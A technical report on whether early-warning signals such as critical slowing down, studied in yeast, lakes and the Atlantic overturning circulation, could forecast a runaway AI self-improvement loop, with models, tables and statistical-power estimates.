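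Researchers can write an equation for the AI self-improvement loop, but they don't know whether its returns ratio is above 1, and its inputs keep changing as companies buy more chips. A rock under constant load is much simpler and can't respond to a forecast, whereas investors, parents, companies and governments can change course. If a warning about AI led companies to slow down, the forecast date would pass without an explosion, and it would be hard to tell whether the warning had been useful or a false alarm.

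A first runaway would have no past cases to compare it with. Boué and colleagues could work out which of their forecasts to trust because they had dozens of eruptions to check them against. For AI, researchers could test forecasts on earlier growth spurts in particular areas, sealing the forecasts in advance as Sornette's group did. This would show how often an acceleration in AI fades and how far ahead anyone can predict its course, but not how a full runaway behaves, since all those spurts would have stopped short of one.

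Good forecasts might still come too late. If an AI forecast, like those at Colima, became reliable only after 80% of the acceleration period had passed, it would arrive about 15 months into the 19-month example given earlier. The tenfold pace would follow less than two months later. A late forecast can still save people living below a volcano, because an evacuation can take only a few hours or days. Legal and institutional safeguards for AI take longer, so they would need to be under way before the forecast arrived.

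## Critical slowing down as a warning of tipping points

Accelerating movements, prices and populations give a sign only once change is already speeding up. Critical slowing down, in which a stable system recovers more and more slowly from small shocks as it nears a tipping point, might be visible earlier. Ecologists and climate scientists have spent about two decades testing whether it is a usable warning.

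### A valley that flattens and disappears

A ball sits at the bottom of a valley, with a low hill on one side and a long drop beyond it. Drag is so strong that the ball's speed depends only on the slope beneath it. After a small push, it rolls back to the bottom. If the valley slowly becomes shallower while the hilltop sinks towards it, the ball stays near the bottom but takes longer to return after a push, because the slopes are gentler. Eventually the bottom and the hilltop meet, the valley disappears, and the ball rolls away, and making the valley slightly deeper again would not bring it back.

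The simplest equation with this behaviour is

dx/dt = μ − x²

Here x is the state of the system, such as the size of a fish population, and μ stands for outside conditions that change slowly. When μ is positive, x stops changing at two values. The value √μ is stable, like the ball in the valley, because x falls when it is above √μ and rises when it is slightly below. The other value, −√μ, is unstable, like the hilltop, and if a shock pushes x below it, x keeps falling. As μ declines to zero, the two values move together and merge, and when μ is below zero, there is no value at which x stops changing. Mathematicians call this a fold, or saddle-node bifurcation. A real system would come to rest in some other state, which this equation leaves out.

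### From slow recovery to rising variance

Suppose a shock moves the system a small distance y away from √μ. Substituting x = √μ + y into the equation gives

dy/dt = −2√μ·y − y²

For small y, the last term is negligible, so the displacement decays as e^(−kt), where the recovery rate k is 2√μ. At the fold, k is zero and the system no longer recovers.

One way to measure k is to disturb the system and time its return. Nobody can do that safely with an ocean current, but natural shocks arrive constantly, and their effects show up in two ordinary statistics. The lag-one autocorrelation is the correlation between one reading and the next, taken an interval Δt later. A share e^(−kΔt) of any displacement is still there at the next reading, and the new shocks in between are unrelated to it, so

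autocorrelation = e^(−kΔt)

The variance measures how widely the readings scatter. Shocks add σ² to it per unit of time. Recovery removes 2k times the variance, because a squared displacement decays twice as fast as the displacement itself. The two balance when

variance = σ²/(2k)

As k falls to zero, the autocorrelation rises towards one and the variance grows without limit. The table gives both for three values of k, with one reading per unit of time and σ equal to 0.1:

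| Conditions (μ) | Stable state | Recovery rate (k) | Time for a shock to halve | Autocorrelation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.0025 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.005 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.73 | 0.67 | 0.0125 |

Most of the signal comes late. Because k is proportional to the square root of μ, it halves only when conditions are three quarters of the way to the fold. If μ declines steadily, the variance is only 41% above its starting value halfway through the decline, and about three times its starting value nine tenths of the way through.

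It helps to have both the variance and the autocorrelation, because either can mislead on its own. The variance also rises if the shocks get bigger, even if recovery hasn't slowed. The autocorrelation doesn't depend on the size of the shocks, but it rises if they start to come in longer runs, such as several warm years together.

The method is attractive because it seems to need no detailed model. Close to a fold, very different systems behave like the equation above once their variables are rescaled. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) brought together work on ecosystems, financial markets and the climate in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*. They argued that although tipping points are extremely difficult to predict, generic signals may show when a wide class of systems is approaching one.

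### Tests in yeast and in a lake

The cleanest test used baker's yeast. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside their walls, so each cell feeds partly on sugar its neighbours have released, and a sparse population grows more slowly than a moderately dense one. In *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* (2012), Dai, Vorselen and colleagues moved a small fraction of each population into fresh sucrose every day. At a dilution factor of 750, they carried over one cell in 750, which had the same effect as a high death rate.

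They first located the fold by experiment. At intermediate dilution factors, populations settled at a steady level if they started above a critical density and died out if they started below it. As the dilution factor rose, the steady level and the critical density moved closer together, and beyond a factor of about 1,600 every population collapsed. A later experiment, reported in *Rate of recovery from perturbations as a means to forecast future stability*, put the tipping point at a factor of about 1,505.

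Dai and colleagues then followed at least 46 replicate populations at each dilution factor for five days. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) began to climb at a factor of around 1,000 and eventually more than quadrupled. The time over which fluctuations stayed correlated grew from less than two days to more than a week, but only past a factor of 1,200. In a separate test, a one-day dose of salt wiped out populations at higher dilution factors, while those at low factors recovered. Skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that some researchers had proposed as another warning signal, showed no systematic change.

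This is strong evidence that the theory describes a living system, but weaker evidence that anyone could use it to warn of a tipping point. Dai and colleagues held each population at a fixed dilution factor and compared dozens of copies, whereas a forecaster usually has only one system, which changes while they observe it.

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (Carpenter, Cole and colleagues, 2011) came closer to that situation. The researchers altered the food web of Peter Lake, a six-acre lake in northern Wisconsin (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Scientists detect early warning signal for ecosystem collapse*), and left nearby Paul Lake alone for comparison. Small plankton-eating fish dominated Peter Lake, which also held 39 adult largemouth bass. The researchers added 42 more in 2008 and 2009, and the bass then produced about 1,300 young. As the bass ate or frightened off the small fish,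 the food web began to change to one dominated by predators.

The team tracked chlorophyll, a measure of algae, with daily samples and sensors that took a reading every five minutes. The variance in Peter Lake was high for much of 2009 and the first half of 2010. During parts of both summers, recovery rates were close to zero and autocorrelations were close to one. Paul Lake, which had the same weather, showed no similar signals. By August 2010 the two lakes' food webs looked alike, so the signals had appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

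In the lake experiment by Carpenter and colleagues, the warning signs appeared while the food web was already reorganising, and the experiment did not test whether removing the added bass at that point would have stopped the change. Carpenter and colleagues describe their conditions as ideal because they changed the lake slowly compared with the lifespan of plankton, sampled it often and had an undisturbed lake beside it.

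Results from ordinary monitoring are less encouraging. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) put their conclusion in their title, *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*. This matters because, according to *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, theory gives the strongest reason to expect the signal in shallow lakes. A review, *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), notes that most research on ecological tipping points still relies on models because long, good records are rare. It also cites a large meta-analysis that seldom detected threshold responses in real ecosystems.

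### Low power and selected cases

Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings, ecologists at the University of California, Davis, raised two statistical objections in 2012. The first was that researchers seldom calculated how often the method would fail. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012), they fitted two models to each of three records. One model described a stable system and the other a system drifting towards a fold. They generated 500 artificial records from each model and checked how well a rising trend in variance told the two groups apart. They compared this with a likelihood test, which directly compares how well the two models fit a record.

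| Record | Number of readings | Approaching collapses caught by rising variance | Caught by the likelihood test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas in a laboratory tank | 16 | 5.0% | 34% |
| Climate record from an Antarctic ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

Both methods were set to give a false alarm for 5% of stable systems. An alarm triggered at random 5% of the time would catch 5% of collapses, so rising variance was practically worthless on the last two records. Using rising variance to catch 90% of collapses would have produced false alarms in 49%, 81% and 93% of stable systems. The test conditions were favourable, because the artificial data came from the same models that the theory assumes.

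The weakness comes partly from how researchers compute the trend. They usually measure the variance in a window that slides along a single record, and different window lengths can give different answers. Neighbouring windows share most of their data, so an accidental rise persists from one to the next and looks like a trend. In one simulation of a stable system, autocorrelation rose with a rank correlation of 0.7, where 1 is an unbroken increase. The likelihood test does much better because it uses the whole record, but it requires a model of how the system approaches the tipping point, which makes the method somewhat less general.

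The other objection is that researchers often test a signal on systems chosen because they collapsed, checking whether the signal came first. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated populations in constant conditions, with no approaching fold, and selected the 266 that died out by chance. Before these collapses, variance and autocorrelation tended to rise more than in the simulated populations as a whole.

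A population in a stable state can reach the point of collapse only through a quick run of losses. Such a run shows up in the data as large, strongly correlated fluctuations, even though the pull back towards the stable state has not weakened. These cases should not count as successful warnings just because a collapse followed. Most populations that wander the same distance return, so a forecaster who raised an alarm each time would usually be wrong. Counting them as successes is an example of the prosecutor's fallacy, named after the courtroom mistake of treating evidence that an innocent person would rarely match as proof that a matching person is guilty.

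The tests of eruption forecasts had a similar gap. Experiments with replicates, like the one on yeast, avoid this gap because researchers count every population, including those that survive.

### A date for the Atlantic circulation

The best-known attempt to predict the date of a tipping point from critical slowing down concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation. This system of currents carries warm, salty surface water north, where it cools, sinks and returns south at depth. The salt helps the water sink, which keeps the current going and brings more salt. Enough fresh water from rain and melting ice could weaken this feedback until the circulation collapsed.

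*Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) uses sea surface temperatures since 1870 as a substitute for direct measurements of the circulation, which are continuous only from 2004. It takes the temperature south of Greenland and subtracts twice the average for all oceans, which is meant to remove the effect of global warming. In sliding 50-year windows, both variance and autocorrelation rose above their natural range around 1970 and stayed there.

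They turned this into a date by assuming that conditions had moved towards a fold at a constant rate since about 1924. Because k² equals 4μ in the equation above, a steady fall in μ makes k² fall in a straight line to zero at the fold. The approach resembles the inverse-rate method for landslides, but extrapolates a measure of stability instead of a speed. One version of the calculation gave 2057. A likelihood method that used the data more fully gave 2065, with a 95% interval from 2037 to 2109, and the fitted model matched the record well.

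Small errors in k make a large difference to such a date. If k halves over 75 years, k² falls to a quarter of its original value, and the fold is 25 years away. An observer whose estimate of the current k is 20% too low would forecast 14 years, and one whose estimate is 20% too high would forecast 42. Errors of that size are realistic. By Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's formula, a 50-year window measures the variance to within about 20% when k is 1 per year, but to within about 32% when k is 0.4. Fluctuations slow as the fold approaches, so the window contains fewer independent readings and the estimate becomes less precise.

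The date also depends on how the substitute record is constructed:

| Global ocean warming subtracted | Estimated tipping year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
| Twice (their choice) | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| Three times | 2068 | 2037–2101 |

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen chose to subtract it twice because that agreed best with a more direct estimate of the circulation between 1957 and 2004.

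Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, tested the likelihood method on artificial data from a system that cannot tip, with an added trend and random shocks that came in longer and longer runs. The method gave a finite tipping date every time. It assumes that a tipping point exists, so the date it gives cannot be evidence for one. When they simulated systems that were approaching a fold, shocks of this kind made the estimated dates too early.

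Ben-Yami and colleagues also object that conditions would keep changing at the past rate only under an extreme scenario in which fossil fuel use grows rapidly. Temperature records have also become more complete since the nineteenth century, and filling gaps in the early data changes the statistics the method relies on. They still think historical records can show whether a part of the climate has lost stability, but not when it will tip.

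### The newest simulations

Nobody has observed a collapse of the modern Atlantic circulation, so researchers test the signals on simulated collapses, with conflicting results. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found up to 250 years of warning in one detailed climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course* (van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra, 2024) found that, in another model, the results of the classical statistics depended on the period analysed.

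Herrera-Marín (2026), in *Memory operator ensembles indicate proximity to criticality in simulated AMOC transitions*, reports that in a much-studied simulation from the same family of models, autocorrelation and variance fell before the collapse instead of rising. His alternative method looks for the slowest-changing pattern in the circulation at all depths. It gave a warning 77 years before the collapse, but the same timing rule failed a blind test on the part of the simulation where the circulation recovers. He therefore uses the method to measure how close the system is to tipping, not to predict when it will tip. In further simulations, it gave a warning before all four collapses with gradual forcing. It missed all three sudden collapses set off by random variation, but for those he had only a single measure of the current's strength.

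Other researchers look for warning signs specific to the Atlantic. Van Westen and colleagues propose monitoring how much fresh water the circulation carries across the ocean's southern boundary, and conclude from observation-based data that the real circulation is on course to tip. In a finer-grained simulation in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026), the Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. Such signs may well be more reliable, but researchers could find them only because they already had a model of this particular collapse.

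In *Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026), the physicist Johannes Lohmann argues that early warning involves a catch-22. An observer who detects critical slowing down still doesn't know whether a major collapse or a minor rearrangement will follow, because the signal is the same for both. Finding out takes a detailed model of the system, which the generic signal was supposed to make unnecessary. In his simple model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, described in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (Lohmann, 2025), the circulation can shut down one region at a time, and different measurements of it then give different trends.

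### Why lost resilience is easier to establish than a date

The recovery rate k describes the system as it is now. A lower k means the system recovers more slowly from a shock, and near a fold it also means a smaller shock would be enough to tip it. The salt test showed this in yeast without any forecast. A manager who learns that a fishery has become more fragile can reduce the catch however far away the fold is.

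Predicting the date of tipping requires much more. The system must really have a fold ahead of it, outside conditions must keep moving towards the fold at a predictable rate, and random shocks must not tip the system first. Shocks become more likely to tip the system as it nears the fold. In the three-row example above, a formula that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen use implies that a shock is practically certain not to tip the system when μ is 0.25. When μ is 0.04, a shock should tip it after roughly 130 units of time on average, even if conditions get no worse.

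Even a loss of resilience has to be inferred from statistics such as variance and autocorrelation. Lohmann points out that in simulated collapses of the Atlantic circulation, variability falls in about as many regions and variables as it rises, and that variance and autocorrelation often conflict. An analyst who checks enough measurements will find some that rise. The evidence is much stronger if the analyst uses theory to choose the measurement in advance and both statistics then rise.

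### What the signal needs

Critical slowing down requires a stable state that the system returns to after a shock, since otherwise there is no recovery to time. Before applying the method to AI, we therefore need to establish whether a self-improvement loop has such a state before it takes off. The stable state must also weaken gradually. *Early warning signals* (2013) maps abrupt shifts and slowing down as overlapping sets, so some abrupt shifts come without slowing down. Slowing down can also occur without an abrupt shift. The signal appeared in an earlier experiment with water fleas, but according to Dai and colleagues the population probably declined smoothly to extinction.

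For the warning to come in time, conditions must change slowly compared with the system's recovery. Lohmann tests faster change by moving the fold equation from well before the fold to well past it in 15 units of time. The valley disappears halfway through, at 7.5, but the state lags behind and runs away only at about 12. Across 10,000 simulated runs, variance and autocorrelation rise strongly only shortly before the runaway, long after the valley has gone. At that point holding conditions steady would no longer save the system, though reversing them quickly still might. The rise is even weaker in a single record, because removing the moving trend also removes part of the signal. These problems are a serious concern for the Atlantic, since greenhouse gases are rising quickly compared with the slow response of the deep ocean.

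The random shocks have to be moderate. Shocks that are too weak produce fluctuations too small to measure above instrument error, and shocks that are too strong tip the system long before the fold. In their model of the Atlantic, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen found that a 50-year window could reveal the higher variance only from about 60 years before the fold. From about 20 years before it, accidental tipping became likely enough to make the signal irrelevant. The signal was therefore usable for about 40 years of an approach that takes more than 130.

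Finally, the observer needs a long, consistent record of the right quantity. Slowing down affects only some of the ways a complicated system can vary. In several climate models, the strength of the Atlantic current shows no warning before the current collapses, even though it is the obvious thing to measure and clearly shows the collapse itself.

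## Whether a self-improvement loop would slow down before it takes off

The argument that critical slowing down would warn of an AI takeoff, the point at which the loop starts to run away, makes four assumptions. The first two are that the loop has a stable state before takeoff, and that changing conditions slowly push it towards a threshold where that state disappears. The other two are that random shocks keep disturbing the loop, which lets observers see how fast it recovers, and that observers have enough data to notice when recovery slows. If all four hold, the warning could come earlier than any based on growth rates.

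### Whether AI research has a stable state

AI capability keeps growing, so the stable state would have to be a steady rate of growth, which economists call a balanced growth path. Suppose the numbers of researchers and chips grow at a constant rate while ideas get harder to find. A lucky discovery would put capability ahead of its trend, but the remaining ideas would be harder to find, so progress would slow until the numbers of researchers and chips caught up.

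This return to trend isn't guaranteed. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which an economy with a research sector converges to balanced growth. But if existing knowledge makes new discoveries much harder, balanced growth can become unstable and give way to repeating cycles. Cunningham and colleagues treat past progress in AI algorithms as roughly balanced because its rate has been steady, though they don't expect this to last if self-improvement takes hold.

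The first premise is therefore reasonable for the period before takeoff. But slowing down also requires the stable state to weaken as AI feedback gets stronger. Two simple models, both calculated for this report with illustrative numbers, give different results on whether it does.

### Growth with diminishing returns

The first model starts from an equation that Cunningham and colleagues use, in which growing research effort raises the growth rate of software efficiency, g, and harder ideas lower it. Separating the effort that people and chips supply from the effort that better AI supplies gives

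dg/dt = g·(λn − b·g)

Here n is the growth rate of human and compute inputs, and λ is the returns to effort. The net drag, b, is the rate at which ideas get harder to find minus the extra effort that AI feedback contributes, so stronger feedback lowers b. Under full automation b equals −ε, so a negative b means hyperbolic growth.

While the drag b is positive, growth is steady at g = λn/b, and a small deviation from this rate fades at rate λn, which does not depend on b.

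Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff, chips and software efficiency have each been growing about threefold a year. If λ is 1, then λn is about 1.1 per year and b starts at 1:

| Net drag b | Steady growth in a year | Doubling time | Time for a shock to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3-fold | 7.6 months | 7.6 months |
| 0.5 | 9-fold | 3.8 months | 7.6 months |
| 0.25 | 81-fold | 1.9 months | 7.6 months |
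| 0.1 | 59,000-fold | 23 days | 7.6 months |

As the drag weakens, growth rises sharply but the speed of recovery stays the same. Recovery depends on the drag, b, multiplied by the steady growth rate, g, and when b falls to a tenth, g rises tenfold, so the product doesn't change. In the ball-in-a-valley picture, the valley stays equally steep while its bottom moves towards a doubling time of zero. At a fold, the bottom of the valley would meet a hilltop, but this model has no hilltop. The model therefore shows growth rising before the runaway, but no critical slowing down.

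It also allows progress to become extremely fast without a tipping point. At a drag of 0.1, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, but the loop is still stable and recovers from shocks, so a signal designed to detect a loss of stability would detect nothing.

Nobody knows whether the drag, b, will reach zero. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a loop with fixed compute and human labour can sustain its acceleration only if two things improve fast enough: the share of research tasks AI can do, and the amount of work it gets from each chip. Tadepalli finds the second is probably the bottleneck. His central estimate of its returns is 1.07 (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52), and anything above 1 is enough. The loop sustained its acceleration in 49% of his simulations, so the drag is about as likely to stay above zero as to fall below it.

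### Advances that trigger other advances

In the second model, progress is a cascade. People start new lines of research at a constant rate, and each advance triggers R others on average within a time τ. If R is 0.5, an advance leads to half an advance on average, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of two including the original.

Let N be the number of advances that can still trigger others. They run out at rate N/τ and new ones appear at rate R·N/τ, so an unusually large burst fades at rate (1 − R)/τ. The correlation time, over which the correlation between readings falls to 37%, is therefore

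correlation time = τ/(1 − R)

Epidemiologists use the same formula for a disease that cannot sustain itself, as *Detecting critical slowing down in high-dimensional epidemiological systems* explains. Neuroscientists apply a version of it to nerve cells that trigger each other. *Sampling effects and measurement overlap can bias the inference of neuronal avalanches* describes how cascades lengthen as R approaches 1. *MR. Estimator, a toolbox to determine intrinsic timescales from subsampled spiking activity* gives an example in which R is 0.98 and the correlation time is 49.5 steps, compared with 50 from the formula above.

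For AI research, suppose τ is three months:

| R | Total advances per original one | Correlation time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 months |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 months |
| 0.8 | 5 | 15 months |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 months |
| 0.98 | 50 | 12.5 years |

Critical slowing down does appear here. But if R rises slowly, the pace of progress rises by the same factor as the correlation time, so critical slowing down gives no earlier warning than a rise in the growth rate would.

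Slower recovery from shocks could still help identify the cause of an acceleration. In this model, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress but leaves the correlation time unchanged, whereas raising R from 0 to 0.5 doubles both. Slower recovery could even reveal feedback that doesn't show up in the pace. If a company halved its human research effort while R rose from 0.5 to 0.75, progress would continue at the same speed, but shocks would last twice as long.

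### What decides between the models

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, studies a loop that behaves like either model, depending on the delay. His R is the extra research productivity that an improvement brings, divided by σ, the rate at which improvements make further progress harder. The productivity arrives after a delay τ. If v is the current pace, a small shock near R = 1 fades at about

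recovery rate ≈ v·σ·(1 − R) / (1 + v·σ·R·τ)

When the delay is negligible, this is v·σ·(1 − R), the same as b·g in the first model. In that case, a pace that is free to rise makes up for the falling drag. When the delay is long compared with the time it takes ideas to get harder, the expression is close to (1 − R)/τ, as in the cascade. A faster pace uses up easy ideas sooner but doesn't by itself shorten the delay, so a loop can start out like the first model and become more like the cascade.

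The next table solves Burtsev's equation with the earlier numbers (σ and λ both 1, inputs tripling each year) and gives the pace time to settle at each value of R:

| R | Steady pace | Recovery rate, no delay | Recovery rate, three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 100% | 77% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 100% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100% | 28% |

Real loops have delays, so some slowing down is likely. But the pace has already quadrupled by the time the recovery rate has roughly halved. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each index point raises research productivity by 9%, against a threshold of 15%, which corresponds to an R of about 0.6.

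### A model of AI as a fold

One 2026 preprint assumes the kind of tipping point that slowing down is known to precede. *A Unified Framework for Single- and Double-Fold Tipping* (2026) adapts an equation from climate research:

dX/dt = F − a·X·(1 − p·X)·(1 − q·X)

X is AI capability, and F is a steadily growing outside push, such as investment or computing power. The term −a·X represents the difficulties that impede AI and pulls capability back towards zero. Feedback, controlled by p, opposes this pull and overcomes it once X is large enough.

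If q is zero, nothing stops the runaway. In the preprint's example, the stable state disappears after about 270 units of time, and capability in the equation reaches infinity about 44 units later. If q is above zero, capability rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off near a ceiling of about 1/q. When q is very small, the ceiling is so high that the rise looks like a runaway for a long time.

Critical slowing down would appear before either a runaway or a bounded jump. A small q hardly affects the low stable state, so the signal would be almost the same in both cases, and an observer couldn't use it to tell which was coming.

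The model's weak point is the pull towards zero that creates its stable state. Harder problems slow progress, but they don't make existing AI systems less capable, and companies would still have their models and algorithms if funding stopped. The equation would make more sense if X were the pace of research, which does fall when money and people leave, but someone would then have to show that small bursts of progress fade while large ones run away. The preprint presents the model as an analogy and doesn't calibrate it to AI data, so it shows what would follow if AI had a fold but gives no evidence that it does.

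### How quickly the threshold approaches

The warning also depends on the loop approaching the threshold slowly. At a recovery rate of 1.1 per year, a shock takes about 11 months to fade to 37% of its size. AI research is changing at least that fast. According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, the share of the company's research and development work that AI handled on its own, with people supervising only at a high level, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

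In standard models of disease outbreaks, critical slowing down should precede the point where each infection causes more than one other. But these signals were hard to see before the second COVID-19 wave because processes unfolded over similar lengths of time, according to *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave*.

In the first model, a rapid fall in the drag leaves the pace no time to reach its steady value. Recovery then does slow down. The table compares a drag that falls steadily from 1 to 0 over ten years with one that does so over two:

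| Net drag b | Ten years: pace | Ten years: recovery rate | Two years: pace | Two years: recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 85% | 1.2 | 62% |
| 0.25 | 2.9 | 73% | 1.6 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 5.2 | 52% | 2.0 | 20% |
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 2.5 | 0% |

The signal looks more promising in the two-year case, where the recovery rate has fallen by more than a third while the pace is up by only about a quarter, but there is little time to measure it. In the equation, the recovery rate (b·g) plus the growth rate of the pace always equals λn. Recovery can therefore slow below λn only while progress is accelerating, and it slows by exactly the growth rate of the pace.

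### What thirty model releases can show

The main difficulty is measuring how long the effects of shocks last. *Anticipating the emergence of infectious diseases* notes that shocks can come from outside a system or arise within it, and AI research has both kinds, such as late chip deliveries and unexpected discoveries.

Suppose an observer has capability scores for 30 model releases in an early period and another 30 in a later one. Autocorrelation rises from 0.5 to 0.7, which means that the recovery rate has roughly halved. The standard error of an autocorrelation ρ estimated from N evenly spaced readings is about

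√((1 − ρ²)/N)

This gives standard errors of 0.16 for the early period and 0.13 for the later one. The standard error of the difference is about 0.2, as large as the rise. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a test would detect the rise only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it 95% of the time would require about 340 releases in each period. At the 60 models a year in the simulations by Ho and colleagues, each period would have to last nearly six years.

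These figures ignore measurement error. If it accounted for half the variation in the scores, both autocorrelations would halve, and the observer would need at least four times as many releases.

Testing internal models every day would remove some of the error but wouldn't solve the problem, because precision depends on how many recoveries fit into the record, and each recovery takes time. Even with perfect continuous readings, the relative error in a recovery rate k measured over T years is about √(2/(kT)). At a rate of 1.1 per year, five years of data leave an error of about 60%, and reducing it to 20% would take about 45 years. A similar problem arises with the Atlantic current. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen calculate that when 50 years of data are just enough to detect higher variance, detecting higher autocorrelation takes about 75. AI research has existed in its present form for a fraction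 of that time. A shorter record would be enough if shocks in a cascade faded within weeks, but recovery would take longer as R approached 1.

*How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions*, a study of two currency pairs, identifies a related limit. More frequent data can help, but the warning period before a transition may be too short for a significant result, and the observer has little control over its length.

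False signals are also likely. An analyst has to remove the trend before measuring autocorrelation. If progress is accelerating and the analyst subtracts a straight line, the remaining scores will stay above zero for a long stretch, then below it, then above it again. This produces high autocorrelation even if every shock fades immediately. *Examining the research methods of early warning signals in clinical psychology* warns that a transition itself raises variance and autocorrelation, and that removing the trend does not fully correct for this when the change is sudden. Apparent slowing down in AI data could therefore be a growth-rate precursor that the analyst has misread.

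*Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show early warning signals without undergoing a critical transition.

### Faster fluctuations after takeoff

Once growth is hyperbolic, there is no steady growth rate to return to, and the timescale shrinks. In the model by Li and colleagues, with an exponent of 0.39 and ideas that each produce a doubling, the average waits for successive ideas are 4.5, 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months. Apart from this shortening, each wait is independent of the one before. An observer watching for fluctuations to last longer would instead see them get shorter.

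Once a loop has crossed the threshold, shocks to its pace grow rather than fade. Under the smooth equation, a discovery that makes progress 1% faster than it would otherwise have been makes it 2% faster halfway between the discovery and the blow-up. Critical slowing down, in which shocks take longer to fade, is therefore at most a sign that a loop is approaching the threshold, and an observer who starts monitoring after the crossing will not see it.

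The point at which a loop becomes self-amplifying may be hard to notice. Burtsev shows that the growth rate of disturbances rises smoothly from zero as R passes 1, so at first the loop looks like ordinary acceleration. However fast research moves, this rate stays below ln(R)/τ, where τ is the delay. With R at 1.1 and his illustrative delay of half a year, a disturbance takes at least 3.6 years to double.

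Measuring R at only one company could also miss the point where the industry's R passes 1. In Burtsev's model, companies use one another's advances, so the industry's R can exceed 1 even while each company's own R is below 1. If two similar companies each had an internal R of 0.7 and gained another 0.4 from the other's work, their combined R would be 1.1.

### The two kinds of precursor compared

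| | Growth-rate precursor | Critical slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| What it detects | Faster progress, whatever the cause | Longer-lasting effects of shocks as feedback strengthens |
| When it appears | When the pace rises, before or after the threshold | Before the threshold, usually while the pace is already rising |
| In the diminishing-returns model | Pace rises as the drag falls | Absent if the pace keeps up with the falling drag |
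| In the cascade model | Pace rises in proportion to 1/(1 − R) | Correlation time rises in proportion to 1/(1 − R) |
| Data needed | Months to a few years of scores, if gains are small and regular | Hundreds of releases or decades of data in the examples above |
| What defeats it | Noisy scores, a few large discoveries, or growth in staff and chips that looks like feedback | A fast approach, a short record, a badly removed trend, or no stable state |

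For AI, growth-rate precursors are the better choice, because they appear in both models and need far less data. But they are a poor guide to where an acceleration is heading. Jafari and colleagues propose tracking the slope of log growth speed against log capability, which points to a blow-up only if it stays above 1 and inputs aren't driving it. One year into the two-year example above, the growing supply of people and chips has pushed the slope above 1, to about 1.3, although the drag is still 0.5 and growth would settle at a steady rate if the drag fell no further. Ord's objection also applies, because a different measure of capability can give a different growth law.

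A company could get around some of these problems by measuring the feedback directly. Burtsev argues that the informative question is whether each gain in AI research ability makes the next gain easier to produce, which might become detectable before the most visible acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to run randomised trials to measure how much research productivity rises with capability. By their estimate, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the loop would sustain itself if switching to the newer model made research 15% more productive. A company could randomly assign the two models to its teams and compare the results. It would need many teams to detect a difference that small, and a measure of research output that reflected real progress. But it wouldn't have to wait for shocks to fade, and it could find out how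 close R was to 1 while the pace of progress still looked normal.

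## Jumps that come without a precursor

Growth-rate precursors and critical slowing down both require something to change gradually before the runaway. But a system can also jump with no gradual change beforehand, or with one that appears only in data nobody collects. Better measurement helps only in the second case, so it matters whether a given kind of jump would show no warning in any measurements or only in the usual ones.

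### Tipping while the stable state holds

Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, sort tipping points by cause. In terms of the ball in a valley:

- In B-tipping (B for bifurcation), the valley slowly flattens until it disappears. The fold described earlier is an example.
- In N-tipping (N for noise), the valley keeps its shape, but random shocks push the ball over the hilltop.
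- In R-tipping (R for rate), the valley keeps its shape but moves sideways so fast that the ball falls behind and the hilltop passes underneath it.

Only bifurcation-induced tipping (B-tipping) requires the stable state to weaken first. Ashwin and colleagues therefore see no reason to expect the usual warning signals before noise-induced tipping (N-tipping) or rate-dependent tipping (R-tipping), and they regard N-tipping as intrinsically unpredictable.

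A simple model shows why R-tipping, which happens when conditions change too fast, can come without warning. A ball rolls towards the bottom of a moving valley at a speed of k times its distance from the bottom. If the valley moves at speed v, the ball trails v/k behind the bottom, and it tips when this gap exceeds the distance from the bottom to the hilltop. If k is 2 per year and the hilltop is 3 units from the bottom, the valley can safely move at up to 6 units a year. At 5 units a year, the ball still recovers from a small push as fast as it would in a stationary valley, so its recovery time doesn't show how close it is to tipping.

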